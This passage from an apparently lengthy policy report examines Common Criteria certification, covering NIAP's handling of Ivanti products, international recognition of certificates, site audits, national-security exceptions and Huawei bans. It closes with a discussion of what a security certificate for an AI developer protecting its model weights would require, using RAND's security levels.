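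Profiles were meant to stop vendors from choosing an easy target, but Ivanti could still choose its product's category. Even if the tests were reproducible, another laboratory repeating them would also have left out the VPN.

NSA officials told the Inspector General that NIAP had no policy for removing products from its list. But NIAP's quality manual already said that its director would withdraw a certificate if evidence conclusively showed that a product no longer met the criteria.

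NIAP has changed several rules since. In February 2025 it began to require vendors to choose a profile that covers a product's core feature. From May, laboratories had to search CISA's website for known flaws. A further change in July allowed NIAP to withdraw certificates from products that US law or a government directive prohibits. The acting head of cybersecurity at the NSA, who replied for NIAP, also promised three improvements:

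- NIAP would search for new flaws after the laboratory's last search, under a procedure due by 30 September 2025.
- It would check for directives against a product before certifying it, starting immediately.
- Its website would list the tested and untested features of each product by February 2026.

NIAP also said that it had removed the Ivanti products. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that it had removed version 22.2 but not the newer versions, which NIAP had certified on 27 June 2025. The newer versions may not have had the old flaws. But NIAP's parent agency, the NSA, had still not withdrawn its directive in August 2025, so when NIAP certified them, the NSA apparently still banned the products from the systems that NIAP certifies products for. When the advisory came out on 23 September 2025, the recommendation about these products was the only one that the Inspector General considered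 unresolved.

### When other states rely on the certificate

NIAP adds the products it certifies to both its own list and the international list of certified products. The Japanese ministry could therefore have found Connect Secure on the international list and treated the American certificate like a Japanese one. It could have read CISA's public warnings, but it probably couldn't have seen the NSA's directive. If NIAP missed a directive from its own parent agency, foreign buyers had little chance of learning about it through the recognition system.

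Without recognition, the Japanese certification body would have had to examine the product itself and might have insisted on testing the VPN. Recognition removes that second check, so one laboratory's omission can affect purchases in every member country. In a composite product, the error can also pass into other certificates. Janovsky's slides trace ROCA through two German certificates to three French ones.

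A second evaluation is worth less if it uses the same methods as the first. About 80 evaluations failed to detect the EUCLEAK vulnerability, so another one in Japan would probably not have found it either. States lose more from recognition when the mistake is local, such as a poorly chosen profile or an outdated search, because a different body might have noticed it.

The other problem is that a certificate covers one version of a product and can rely on a vulnerability search done before the certificate's issue date. When NIAP certified the Ivanti products, the laboratory's second search was 17 days old. Without it, the most recent search would have been more than four months old.

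Vendors can have minor changes added to an existing certificate through a maintenance update. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates that followed the disclosure of a vulnerability. One update, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. In another case, the vendor changed the manual so that users would keep the vulnerable feature switched off, but the feature seems to have stayed in the product. In several updates, a flaw was dismissed as outside the scope of the evaluation, but the reasons were in reports the public can't read.

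Foreign buyers can learn little even from the withdrawal of a certificate, because the public record doesn't include the reason it ended early. The researchers found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, and only two of those products had a known vulnerability. Most of the others presumably ended for reasons unrelated to publicly known flaws.

Recognition would be safer if the country that issued a certificate had to tell the others promptly about new flaws and withdrawals. BSI gave such a notice through the SOG-IS process, though Estonia's experience with ROCA suggests that a notice also has to name the shared component. The recognising state still has to check a product's current condition before buying it, even if an earlier version was certified.

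### Flaws that evaluators find before certification

A list of failures in certified products leaves out the flaws that evaluators found in time. Vendors fix many of these before the product goes on sale, so the flaws never reach the public database and the sec-certs study could not count them.

NIAP's officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, that evaluations found software flaws in nearly all products and led to an average of two or three fixes per product. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) also reports that six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed products. Fifteen of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products said they had benefited.

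This is a fair reply to anyone who concludes from ROCA or Ivanti that evaluation is useless. If one of those two or three fixes closed a way past the administrator's login, it could easily justify the cost of evaluation. But NIAP and the vendors had reasons to speak well of the programme, and an average number of fixes doesn't show how serious the flaws were. One laboratory said all 90 products it had evaluated had flaws in their documentation, but those flaws may not have put any user at risk.

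Vendors could also remove a faulty feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it, and customers would then receive a certified product with the flaw still in it.

GAO concluded that nobody had measured how effective the programme was. The laboratories had records of flaws and fixes, but NIAP had not collected them and said that confidentiality agreements with vendors made this difficult. GAO suggested publishing totals, which would not reveal any company's secrets. The Defense Department agreed and said NIAP was already looking into ways to measure its results.

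A separate review for the US government reached a similar conclusion two months earlier. In *Summary of the Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)*, Larsen, Burton and colleagues (2006) called the programme useful but could not get enough evidence on costs and benefits to make a rigorous business case for it.

If NIAP did collect the figures, they don't seem to have settled the question. In 2023 Janovsky and colleagues wrote that systematic knowledge about the security of certified products was still missing, so they built their own dataset. Their study measured the flaws that remained after certification. Measuring what evaluation achieves would also require the laboratories' records of the flaws they found before certification, including whether the vendor fixed each one or only moved it outside the scope of the evaluation.

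## Certifying places rather than products

A chip with a sound design can still be unsafe, for example if a thief copied the design files from the maker's network or an employee changed the source code just before production. From EAL3 upwards, evaluators therefore also examine the places where a company develops and makes its product. Since 2007 the Common Criteria have had a procedure for certifying such a place separately, so that laboratories can reuse the result for many products. This is the closest the Common Criteria come to certifying a company's own defences.

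### Why evaluators visit factories

The main requirement is ALC_DVS (development security). The developer has to describe the physical, procedural and personnel measures that protect the product's design and implementation from theft and tampering, and show that staff follow them. ALC_DVS.2, the stricter of its two versions, also requires the developer to explain why those measures are sufficient. In evaluations at high assurance levels, the laboratory usually checks the measures on site.

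Secrecy at the factory affects whether a smart card passes. The invented attack on an identity card scored 27 points, six of them for the confidential design documents the attacker needed. If an employee put those documents on the internet and they no longer earned any points, the same attack on the same chip would score 21. That is only Moderate, so the card would fail even at AVA_VAN.4.

Site visits are simple when a company designs and tests everything in one building. But Common Criteria's *Site Certification* (2007) describes developers with a dozen or more sites around the world, each product using a different selection of them. Some sites also work for several developers. A mask shop, which makes the stencils for printing circuits onto chips, may be involved in evaluations by different laboratories under different national schemes.

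Suppose six card makers use the same factory and each has two products evaluated a year. If every evaluation includes a visit, the factory receives 12 teams of auditors a year, all asking much the same questions. A certificate for the factory itself, valid for two years, could replace up to 24 visits with one.

BSI led the work on a solution. *Site Certification Process* (Sonnenberg, 2006), presented at a conference in September 2006, reported growing demand from developers who wanted to save time and money. It also described an "obvious imbalance" between the security that the criteria required of a product and what they required of the site where it was made. BSI and several laboratories tested the procedure on real sites, and the guidance came out in October 2007.

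### From site security target to certificate

The company starts by writing a site security target, the equivalent of a product's security target. It gives the site's address, the organisations that work there and what they do, the threats, the security requirements and the strength of attacker that the site should withstand.

The company decides what counts as the site, which can be its whole development operation, one floor of a building, or parts of several locations. This creates the same problem as with firewalls, because a chip maker could have its design office certified but leave out the office from which administrators run the designers' computers. The Common Criteria guidance requires the site's name to make clear if the evaluation covered only part of a location, but it has no equivalent of a protection profile for sites, so customers had no standard scope to insist on.

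The assets are the files, documents and processes whose theft or alteration would harm a product. For each threat, the company names an attacker, an asset and what the attacker does to it. The guidance gives these examples:

- a paid hacker copies confidential design files over the network
- a malicious employee who knows the source code very well modifies it
- a cleaner steals design documents
- an employee makes an honest mistake in the design

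The laboratory first checks that the target makes sense, then examines the company's documents and visits the site. Since the certificate isn't tied to a product, evaluators mostly look at procedures. For example, they check that the company has a process for labelling every chip correctly, rather than checking the label on a particular chip. They can look at records from earlier products and ask staff whether they know the rules.

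If the certification body is satisfied with the laboratory's report, it issues a certificate that is valid for a limited time. Small changes to the site can go through a maintenance update, while larger ones require recertification. After the certificate expires, the site can be certified again only through a new evaluation.

atsec's *How to Write Site Security Targets* (2006) explains that evaluators elsewhere must then be able to use the result without repeating the work or rereading all the evidence. But they can learn fairly little from the site security target alone. It may be public, so the company can leave out confidential details, and it mainly describes what the site receives from other sites and supplies to them. An evaluator can learn from it that the site should withstand attackers with High potential, but probably not where the site's alarms are located.

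### Combining several sites

Suppose a company designs a chip in Munich, has the masks made in France and the chips produced in Taiwan, and all three sites have certificates. The laboratory evaluating the chip has to check that the certificates are still valid and that each assumes an attacker at least as strong as the one assumed for the chip. A chip evaluated at AVA_VAN.5 can't rely on a factory that was only assessed against Moderate attackers.

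The laboratory must also check that the sites' security arrangements fit together, a step called splicing. The French mask shop might have been certified on the assumption that customers encrypt the designs they send, while the designers in Munich assume that the mask shop's courier will keep an unencrypted drive safe. A thief could then steal the design in transit even if both sites deserved their certificates. The Common Criteria guidance calls splicing the most crucial point of the whole process.

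If one of the sites has no certificate, the laboratory evaluates it as part of the product evaluation. If the company later moves its testing from Cologne to Berlin, only the new site needs evaluating.

The guidance illustrates the savings with a product certified in Australia whose developer has sites all over the world. Nearby national schemes certify the sites, and the Australian scheme checks that the results fit together. Otherwise an Australian laboratory would have to go on "an extensive world tour", and perhaps repeat it for the next product.

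### What European auditors check

The Common Criteria's evaluation handbook doesn't specify how much site security is enough, so each evaluator had to decide. The SOG-IS members therefore wrote common minimum requirements for smart cards and similar devices, and the EU has adopted them for the EUCC. The version in ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) draws on the experience of developers, evaluators and certification bodies, and is meant to protect against attackers with High potential. The table gives some of its requirements, with examples of how a site might meet them.

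| Area | What the site has to achieve | Typical solution |
|---|---|---|
| Building | One layer of protection that detects intruders and another that stops them | Fence with vibration sensors, brick walls, barred windows |
| Entry | Access only for people who need it, with a log of every attempt | Badge and PIN, with a one-person entry lock for the most sensitive rooms |
| Staff | Background checks, a duty of confidentiality that outlasts the job, immediate loss of access on dismissal | References and a criminal record check |
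| Designs and keys | Protection according to how sensitive they are, with two authorised people present for the most critical work | Encrypted files or a separate network |
| Transport | The recipient can tell whether anyone has tampered with or stolen from the shipment | Numbered seals, a locked van with no other cargo, two people, satellite tracking |
| Scrap | Nobody can learn anything confidential from the remains | A mill that cuts every edge of each chip three times, recorded on camera |

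The requirements also cover network security, remote working, monitoring and how the company handles security incidents. A second version replaced the 2023 text on 16 December 2025, according to ENISA's web page *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2024), so some details may have changed.

Auditors can test the rule for buildings fairly objectively. The walls, doors and windows must withstand a break-in for longer than the guards take to arrive. If the guards arrive eight minutes after an alarm, a window that a burglar can break through in three isn't good enough.

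This test is harder to apply to computers. At sites that handle only electronic data, ENISA accepts a network as the second layer if it requires strong credentials and staff keep no product data on local drives. But an intruder who has stolen an administrator's credentials may get through without delay, and perhaps without setting off an alarm.

Some requirements also depend on where the site is. Companies must carry out background checks in line with local law, so auditors may see a full criminal record check in one country and only a call to a former employer in another. Both sites could pass, although a foreign government might reasonably trust one workforce more than the other.

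The auditors still have to use their judgement. A company must meet every objective that applies to it, but it can replace the suggested measures if it justifies the change. In *Experience with the JIL document*, van Swieten says the requirements made audit checklists easier to write. A developer that took a different approach had to show that its protection was at least as good. He had also begun to use the requirements for sites from which staff administer networks, so the method isn't limited to factories.

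Many companies already have a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security. ENISA considers the certificate "neither necessary nor sufficient" for passing a Common Criteria evaluation. It covers a company's system for managing risks, whereas the site requirements concern whether the company's protection is enough for a particular kind of product and attacker.

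Auditors can skip most of the many factories that supply a payment terminal's parts, such as resistors and memory chips. They have to visit the sites that develop the terminal, assemble it and load its first keys, plus any others that a protection profile names. The final assembly site has to check that incoming security parts are genuine and intact, and auditors rely heavily on that check because they don't visit every supplier.

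### What an audit can miss

An intelligence service could spend months getting into a chip maker's network, or pay an engineer to copy the designs. A site certificate is weak evidence that the company would withstand either attack. Product evaluations assume an attacker rated no higher than High, and site certificates use the same scale. A patient service with inside help and knowledge of undisclosed software flaws could well be Beyond High.

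The Common Criteria procedure is also limited because it relies on documents, records, interviews and a visit, not on a long secret attempt to break in. Auditors can see that a badge reader blocks a stranger. They can also check that the company reviews its logs, as the European requirements expect, but this doesn't show that its staff would recognise a careful intruder.

Insiders are especially hard to detect, since an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service may have excellent references and no criminal record. The rule that two people must be present for the most critical work is probably a better defence than vetting, unless the service has recruited both.

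The host government could also be the attacker. If it secretly ordered a factory to hand over designs, the managers would presumably hide this from foreign auditors, who see only what the company shows them.

Good site security is also no evidence that the design is good. The EUCLEAK flaw was in Infineon's own library, so a perfectly guarded factory would still have produced vulnerable chips.

### Who sends the auditors

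As with products, the company applies to a national scheme, and a laboratory approved by that scheme audits the site. The auditors come because the company wants a certificate, not because one government has the right to inspect sites in another country. A site can therefore be in a country that issues no certificates.

ANSSI, the French certification body, published Sii's *Site Security Target Lite* (2018) for an office in Gdańsk, Poland. Poland didn't start issuing recognised certificates until 2023 or later, so Sii had to seek one abroad. Another site security target, from ANSSI (2019), aims at EAL6, names the French laboratory SERMA as the evaluator, and refers to both the 2007 guidance and the European minimum requirements.

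Under this arrangement, a company can look for an easy auditor, a weakness that Drimer and colleagues also saw in product evaluations. The risk may be greater for sites, because a lenient factory audit can affect the buyers of every card made there until the certificate expires, rather than the buyers of one card.

### Which states accept the result

The CCRA doesn't require its members to accept site certificates. The Common Criteria guidance belongs to a class of documents for which the members need not recognise each other's results, and Article 2 of the 2014 text covers only certificates for products and protection profiles.

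Product certificates don't oblige members to accept much about a developer's site security either, because ALC_DVS starts at EAL3, above the usual limit for recognition. When the Swedish laboratory examines the company's offices for an EAL4 evaluation, Japan doesn't have to accept that part of the work. A collaborative profile could include ALC_DVS, though most seem too shallow for that.

Acceptance goes further in Europe, but it is informal. According to TrustCB's *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?*, site certification was never formally part of the SOG-IS agreement. The Dutch, French, German and Spanish certification bodies have had a working-level agreement for more than a decade to accept each other's site audit reports. All four had qualified for the smart-card domain, so they already knew each other's work well.

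They exchange site technical audit reports (STARs). According to ENISA's *Star Methodology* (2025), a STAR contains the information that other laboratories and certification bodies need to reuse an audit, for the same developer's products or another's. The French body can therefore see what the German auditors found, which is much more detail than Japan gets from a Swedish firewall certificate.

The EUCC regulation doesn't define site certification, and some manufacturers feared that national bodies would stop accepting each other's site audits. TrustCB, a certification company, reports that it raised the matter with the main national bodies and that they will continue to accept them. It has also launched its own site certification scheme, and its paper *Site Certification* promises audit reports that public and private schemes can reuse. TrustCB has an interest in reassuring customers, but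 ENISA completed its methodology for the reports in December 2025, so the EU evidently expects laboratories to keep sharing audits, with or without a separate site certificate.

On 19 December 2025, Germany's BSI certified a family of Infineon chips under the EUCC at AVA_VAN.5. According to data extracted by sec-certs, the certification report cites site audit reports for Infineon's premises in Dresden and Munich. TÜV Informationstechnik, the laboratory that evaluated the chips, wrote both audit reports, which are confidential. A buyer can therefore find out that auditors examined the two sites, but not what problems they found. The chip certificate is valid until December 2030, and either site could change considerably before then.

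The agency that runs Japan's certification scheme hosts a copy of SOG-IS's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* on its website, so Japanese evaluators can compare a site with the same list that European evaluators use. This doesn't commit Japan to accepting a German audit. Similarly, China didn't accept Swedish certificates even though both countries used the same standard.

If Japanese officials wanted to rely on the audit of Infineon's Dresden site, they would probably have to ask for the confidential report. Infineon might be reluctant to agree, because the report could show an attacker where the site's defences are weakest. The four European bodies have had years to build the trust needed to share such reports. A government outside the group may have to send its own auditors instead, if the company allows it.

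## What states withhold from recognition on national security grounds

The CCRA and the SOG-IS agreement both let member governments ignore each other's certificates when their own secrets are at stake. The United States has its own list of approved products for its most sensitive systems. Several governments have banned equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, even though members of both agreements had certified some of its products.

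### The exception for classified information

Article 3 of the CCRA's 2014 text lets a member decline to recognise a certificate if recognition would conflict with national, international or European law. A member can also decline if an agency is considering the product for a use that involves protecting classified information or information with an equivalent official marking.

A refusal over classified information applies only to the use that involves it. Suppose Japan's defence ministry wants the Swedish firewall for a network that carries secret plans. It can disregard the Swedish certificate and order its own tests, but the agriculture ministry, which handles no classified information, should still accept the certificate. Japan doesn't have to claim that the Swedish certification body did anything wrong, so it can refuse without starting a dispute. But each government decides what to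 classify, so a member could widen the exception by classifying more.

The 2010 SOG-IS agreement has nearly the same clause, which limits a refusal to "that application only". Under SOG-IS (1999), states already had no obligation to recognise a certificate for such a use. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were then recognising each other's certificates up to EAL7, so even governments that trusted each other's most demanding evaluations wanted this exception.

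An earlier CCRA text on the Common Criteria website specifies that the exceptions in Article 3 do not apply to separate agreements that members may make for sensitive government systems. Two governments that agreed to accept each other's evaluations for secret networks would therefore have to write their own exceptions.

International organisations also have their own rules. NATO's *Technical and Implementation Directive on Introducing Secure Systems and Solutions* (2021) covers commercial products in NATO systems, and the alliance keeps its own product catalogue. The Council of the EU's *List of approved cryptographic products (LACP) for protecting EU Classified Information (EUCI)* (2015) names the encryption products the Council has approved under its security rules. EU states therefore use a separate process to decide which encryption may protect their shared secrets, although they now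 have a common certification scheme.

### The American list

In the United States, CNSSP No. 11, a policy of the interagency Committee on National Security Systems, requires departments to choose commercial IT products for national security systems from NIAP's Product Compliant List. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, these systems include those used for classified information, intelligence, military command and weapons, but not those used for routine administration.

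The American policy on national security systems covers more than Article 3's exception for classified information, because a computer built into a weapon can count as a national security system even if it holds no classified information. For systems that hold no such information, the United States would have to rely on the exception for conflicts with national law, and it is debatable whether that exception covers an interagency policy.

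The January 2000 version of the policy was more open to foreign certificates, treating evaluation under the international recognition arrangement as an alternative to evaluation by NIAP. GAO reported that evaluated products became compulsory for national security systems in July 2002, so a US command could have met the requirement with a German certificate. NIAP explained in its *Announcements*, archived in January 2009, that it no longer posted products certified abroad, because the international portal already listed them. Their absence from NIAP's list made little difference while foreign certificates counted directly. Under the current policy, dated February 2025, only products on that list qualify.

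A foreign certificate can still help a product get onto the list. Suppose the Swedish company wants to sell its firewall to the US Army. *Scheme Note 21* (2019) from CSEC, the certification body within FMV, sets out the procedure for products it has certified. Swedish certification has since moved to the EUCC, so the details may have changed.

1. The company chooses a protection profile that NIAP has approved, and CSEC tells NIAP about the evaluation before it starts.
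2. During certification, CSEC checks that the laboratory has taken account of NIAP's published decisions on the profile.
3. The company sends NIAP the certificate, the certification report, the security target, the administrators' instructions and the laboratory's report on the test activities. CSEC doesn't review that last report, because it has no say in the listing.
4. NIAP may carry out a further review. If it wants changes, the Swedish laboratory may have to redo part of the evaluation, and CSEC may charge for a new certification decision.
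5. NIAP decides whether to list the firewall.

NIAP also checks the encryption. atsec's *What NIAP's Latest CAVP Mapping Means for CNSA Compliance* explains that a product evaluated abroad needs a mode that allows only algorithms from the Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) suite, and clear instructions for turning it on. The Swedish firewall could still offer other algorithms to customers elsewhere. The company avoids a second full evaluation but still depends on an American decision.

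### What the NSA checks itself

The NSA sets further conditions for commercial products that protect classified information. Its Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) programme combines layers of such products, normally from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one layer doesn't expose the data. NSA (2023) gives cost and speed as reasons to prefer certified commercial products to government-developed equipment.

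The NSA's *CSfC Components List* allows a vendor to use an American or a foreign laboratory, but requires its product to be on NIAP's list first. The NSA then considers the vendor's record of fixing vulnerabilities, its supply chain, and any foreign ownership, control or influence. The vendor must also sign an agreement to fix vulnerabilities promptly.

| Where an American agency would use the Swedish firewall | What the Swedish certificate contributes | What else the company needs |
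|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office network | The same weight as an American certificate, if the agency asks for one | The agency's decision to buy |
| National security system | Evidence for NIAP, which saves most of the testing | A place on NIAP's list |
| CSfC solution for classified information | The same evidence | A place on NIAP's list, then the NSA's approval of the product and an agreement with the vendor |

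Some products evaluated abroad pass these checks. Teron Labs, an Australian laboratory, evaluated products from Juniper, HPE Aruba and Northrop Grumman that are on the NSA list. All three suppliers are American, but the list also includes phones from South Korea's Samsung, so foreign ownership doesn't rule a product out.

The NSA used to reserve the most rigorous testing for itself. In 2006 GAO reported that if an evaluation included assurance components above EAL4, the NSA had to test that portion of the product. The CCRA then covered certificates only up to EAL4, so no foreign certificate could replace the NSA's testing.

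That rule seems to have lost its purpose. NIAP no longer uses assurance levels, and atsec notes that NIAP requires exact conformance with its approved profiles. A vendor can't add EAL5 requirements to such an evaluation, so there is normally nothing above EAL4 for the NSA to test. The NSA still makes the final decision on classified uses, but it now bases that decision partly on who the supplier is.

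### Huawei's certificates and exclusion

In 2020 Spain's certification body certified the software of a Huawei 5G base station at EAL4 with additions. Sweden belonged to the SOG-IS agreement, so it was expected to recognise such certificates up to EAL4. That October, Sweden's telecoms regulator barred Huawei equipment from new 5G networks on the advice of the armed forces and the security service.

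Recognition only required Sweden to treat Huawei's Spanish certificate like a Swedish one. Sweden's ban was on the supplier, so a Swedish certificate wouldn't have helped Huawei either. Sweden therefore didn't need the exception for classified information, which would hardly have covered a public mobile network.

Other members had acted earlier. In August 2018 Australia warned its telecoms operators about suppliers whose governments could give them orders outside the normal legal process. That month a US law barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's telecoms equipment. NIAP's Policy Letter #26 followed in March 2019. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, products that NIAP evaluates for national security systems must not be subject to a legal ban, and NIAP can refuse a product that the government will soon prohibit. NIAP would therefore have had to reject a product like Huawei's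 before any testing, although the Spanish body evaluated it on its technical merits.

These governments were mainly concerned about what Huawei might do after certification, which a certificate could not settle. The Spanish laboratory examined one version of the software, but a telecoms supplier sends out updates for years and often has engineers working on the network. If the Chinese government ordered Huawei to add a hidden function to an update, even a correct evaluation of the original version would not reveal it. Visits to the developer's sites don't resolve this concern either, because evaluators don't judge whether a company would resist an order from its own government.

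The United Kingdom tried to deal with this by inspecting products much more closely. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who had British security clearance. From 2014 a board chaired by a senior GCHQ official oversaw it. Unlike a Common Criteria laboratory, the centre examined Huawei's products year after year and advised the government on the risk to British networks.

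In 2019 the oversight board of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre said it could give only limited assurance, because the centre had found serious faults in Huawei's software engineering. The centre also could not reliably confirm that the source code it had inspected was the code running in British networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not think the Chinese state had caused these defects. The evaluation centre could therefore tell the government a lot about Huawei's competence but very little about how the company would respond to an order from Beijing.

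In July 2020 the British government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove it by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was new American sanctions that restricted Huawei's supply of chips. The NCSC expected Huawei to redesign its products around other chips, and doubted its own ability to manage the resulting risk. Even an inspection centre devoted to one supplier couldn't give lasting confidence when the supplier's products and political circumstances kept changing.

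### Rival states in the same arrangement

The CCRA's members include states that distrust each other. India and Pakistan, which have fought several wars, both signed the 2014 text, as did Greece and Turkey, which have long disputed territory in the Aegean Sea.

Greece was already a member when Turkey joined, so under the unanimity rule of 2000 it must have agreed then and again when Turkey began to issue certificates. India and Pakistan also joined after 2000, and whichever joined second would have needed the other's consent.

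Common Criteria India's *International Partners* states that all signatories, including Pakistan, recognise certificates from issuing members. So far, India and Turkey issue certificates, while Pakistan and Greece only accept them. Pakistan therefore has no certificates for India to recognise, although it plans to recognise India's.

The commitment barely constrains Pakistan. Its army can decline an Indian certificate for any classified use, and its civilian ministries can buy another product. In return, Pakistan gets a long list of evaluated products, most of them from companies in neither country. Its membership therefore doesn't show that any Pakistani agency would rely on an Indian certificate for something important.

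### Two views of the exception

The exception may make such broad recognition possible. Many of the members' representatives are intelligence or defence agencies, which could hardly promise to accept any member's certificate for a network that carries military secrets. Because Article 3 excuses them from this, they can cooperate on ordinary firewalls without first settling how far they trust each other with secrets. The American policy of 2000 accepted foreign certificates for national security systems, but this was a national choice that the United States could later reverse without leaving the CCRA.

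The rival states' choices about joining are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Since the arrangement isn't legally binding, Pakistan might have joined even without Article 3. China and Russia stayed out even though the same exception was available to them, so it evidently doesn't remove every objection to joining.

A critic could argue that the exception makes recognition worthless where it matters most. The best evidence comes from the United States, where federal policy in 2006 required evaluated products for national security systems but made them optional elsewhere, according to GAO. Under today's rules, American buyers who must have an evaluated product can't rely on a Swedish certificate alone, and many of those who could accept one aren't required to buy evaluated products.

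This criticism goes too far, because NIAP and the NSA still use foreign laboratories' work. Juniper did not have to repeat all of its Australian evaluation in the United States. The United States withholds the final decision, but making that decision at home doesn't guarantee a better one. For example, NIAP put Ivanti's products on its own list while attackers were exploiting them.

States did not need the exception in Article 3 to ban Huawei. Sweden, for example, could have excluded the company without it, because recognising a certificate has never meant trusting the product's manufacturer.

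## What a certificate of an AI developer's security would have to cover

The governments that excluded Huawei were worried that a supplier might compromise their networks. With AI developers, governments also have to worry that someone might attack the supplier. A developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission.

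Stealing a model is attractive because training one costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites an estimate of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief could also remove the developer's safeguards and pass the model on, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda.

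As of December 2025, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). RAND counted one leak of a leading model, arguably two. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Weights, secrets and where they are

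The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them and copying them takes time. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the hardware let only 100 kilobytes per second leave the building, the same theft would take about 231 days, giving the security team much longer to notice it.

A developer's training secrets are harder to protect than its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these secrets as the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. An employee can give one away in a conversation, so limiting connection speeds doesn't help much. The main defence is to divide up the knowledge so that few people know all of it. The paper grades this protection on a separate five-level scale and accepts that a company might choose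 level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its secrets. A certificate for "level 4" would therefore have to state whether it covers the weights, the secrets or both.

Auditors would also need to know where all the weights are. RAND distinguishes five settings: training, research on trained models, the company's own use, the online service for customers, and copies that other organisations run themselves. A Californian developer, for example, might train its model in a cloud company's data centre in Texas, let researchers in London experiment on it, and serve European customers from rented machines in Ireland. The guards and technicians in Texas and Ireland would work for other companies, which may not want a customer's auditors in their buildings.

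Weights can also be in less obvious places. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force, which plans defences against the most capable states, said that some researchers still had weights on their laptops. A thief needs only one copy. If the developer had its Texas data centre certified but left out the London office, the gap would be like the firewall maker's omission of remote management, except that the firewall's buyer could switch remote management off.

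Copies of model weights on customers' machines are even harder to control. The company OPAQUE has published a standard for locking weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

A developer also keeps changing. A buyer can use a firewall's version number to check whether the laboratory examined the same version. A developer may hire people, rent machines and rewrite software every week, so an audit of its defences in March might be out of date by April. Auditors could instead examine how the company controls changes, for example whether its security team must approve every new cluster before it receives model weights, but they would have to return often to check the records.

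### RAND's five levels of attacker

The scale most people use comes from a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It has five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should withstand. The measures below are a small selection from RAND's benchmarks.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access controls, internal reviews |
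| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights even while in use |
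| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

To build the scale, RAND's researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover. With help from more than 30 experts, they rated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They generally assigned a defence to the lowest level at which an attacker could plausibly use the method it was meant to stop. Eight methods were probably feasible only for attackers at SL4 or SL5, so a company worried only about criminals could ignore them.

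Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

RAND described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and in 2024 it thought no company could yet reach SL5. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels, because some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An auditor applying the SL4 benchmark would therefore be checking measures that some experts consider excessive and others useless. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most.

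### From benchmarks to draft standards

Researchers have since turned parts of the scale into something closer to a standard. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 methods of attack. It adapts the controls from SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security measures, and RAND expects companies could introduce them in six to 12 months. An auditor could check a company against this list much more easily than against the 2024 benchmarks.

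*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is the SL5 Task Force's first draft of a standard for the top level. Its assumed threat is an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft covers measures that companies must plan years ahead to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, much as vendors help write collaborative protection profiles.

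Under the draft, a developer would keep its model weights in enclaves, each inside one building and on a network with no outside connection. Only approved and signed software could run there. A physical limit on outgoing data would make theft impractical even if other defences failed. Links between buildings would need two encryption devices from different suppliers, each validated under FIPS 140-3 at Level 3 or above. Two people would have to authorise critical operations.

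Thiergart and colleagues did not know whether a private company could vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether any long-distance link could be made safe from a capable state. If no link can be made safe, companies might have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model in several places. Suppliers also need time, because the security claims for current commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks.

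RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built SL5 facility for running finished models, protected partly by data diodes. Governments could already certify the diodes under the Common Criteria, but they would still have to assess the facility as a whole.

The US government is working on its own guidance. NIST's July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), analyses threats to AI data centres and makes basic recommendations. It responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). NIST's agenda for a workshop that month (2026) also listed a talk on a data centre security standard framework by CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards.

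Most of this work relies on American rules. RAND's SL4 benchmark refers to FedRAMP's requirements for cloud services, and the SL5 draft uses building standards from US intelligence agencies. The CCRA's committee would not let a collaborative profile depend on one country's arrangements, and a shared standard for AI developers would need to be edited to remove its reliance on American rules before a Japanese or French authority could apply it.

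### Why a security level is not an EAL

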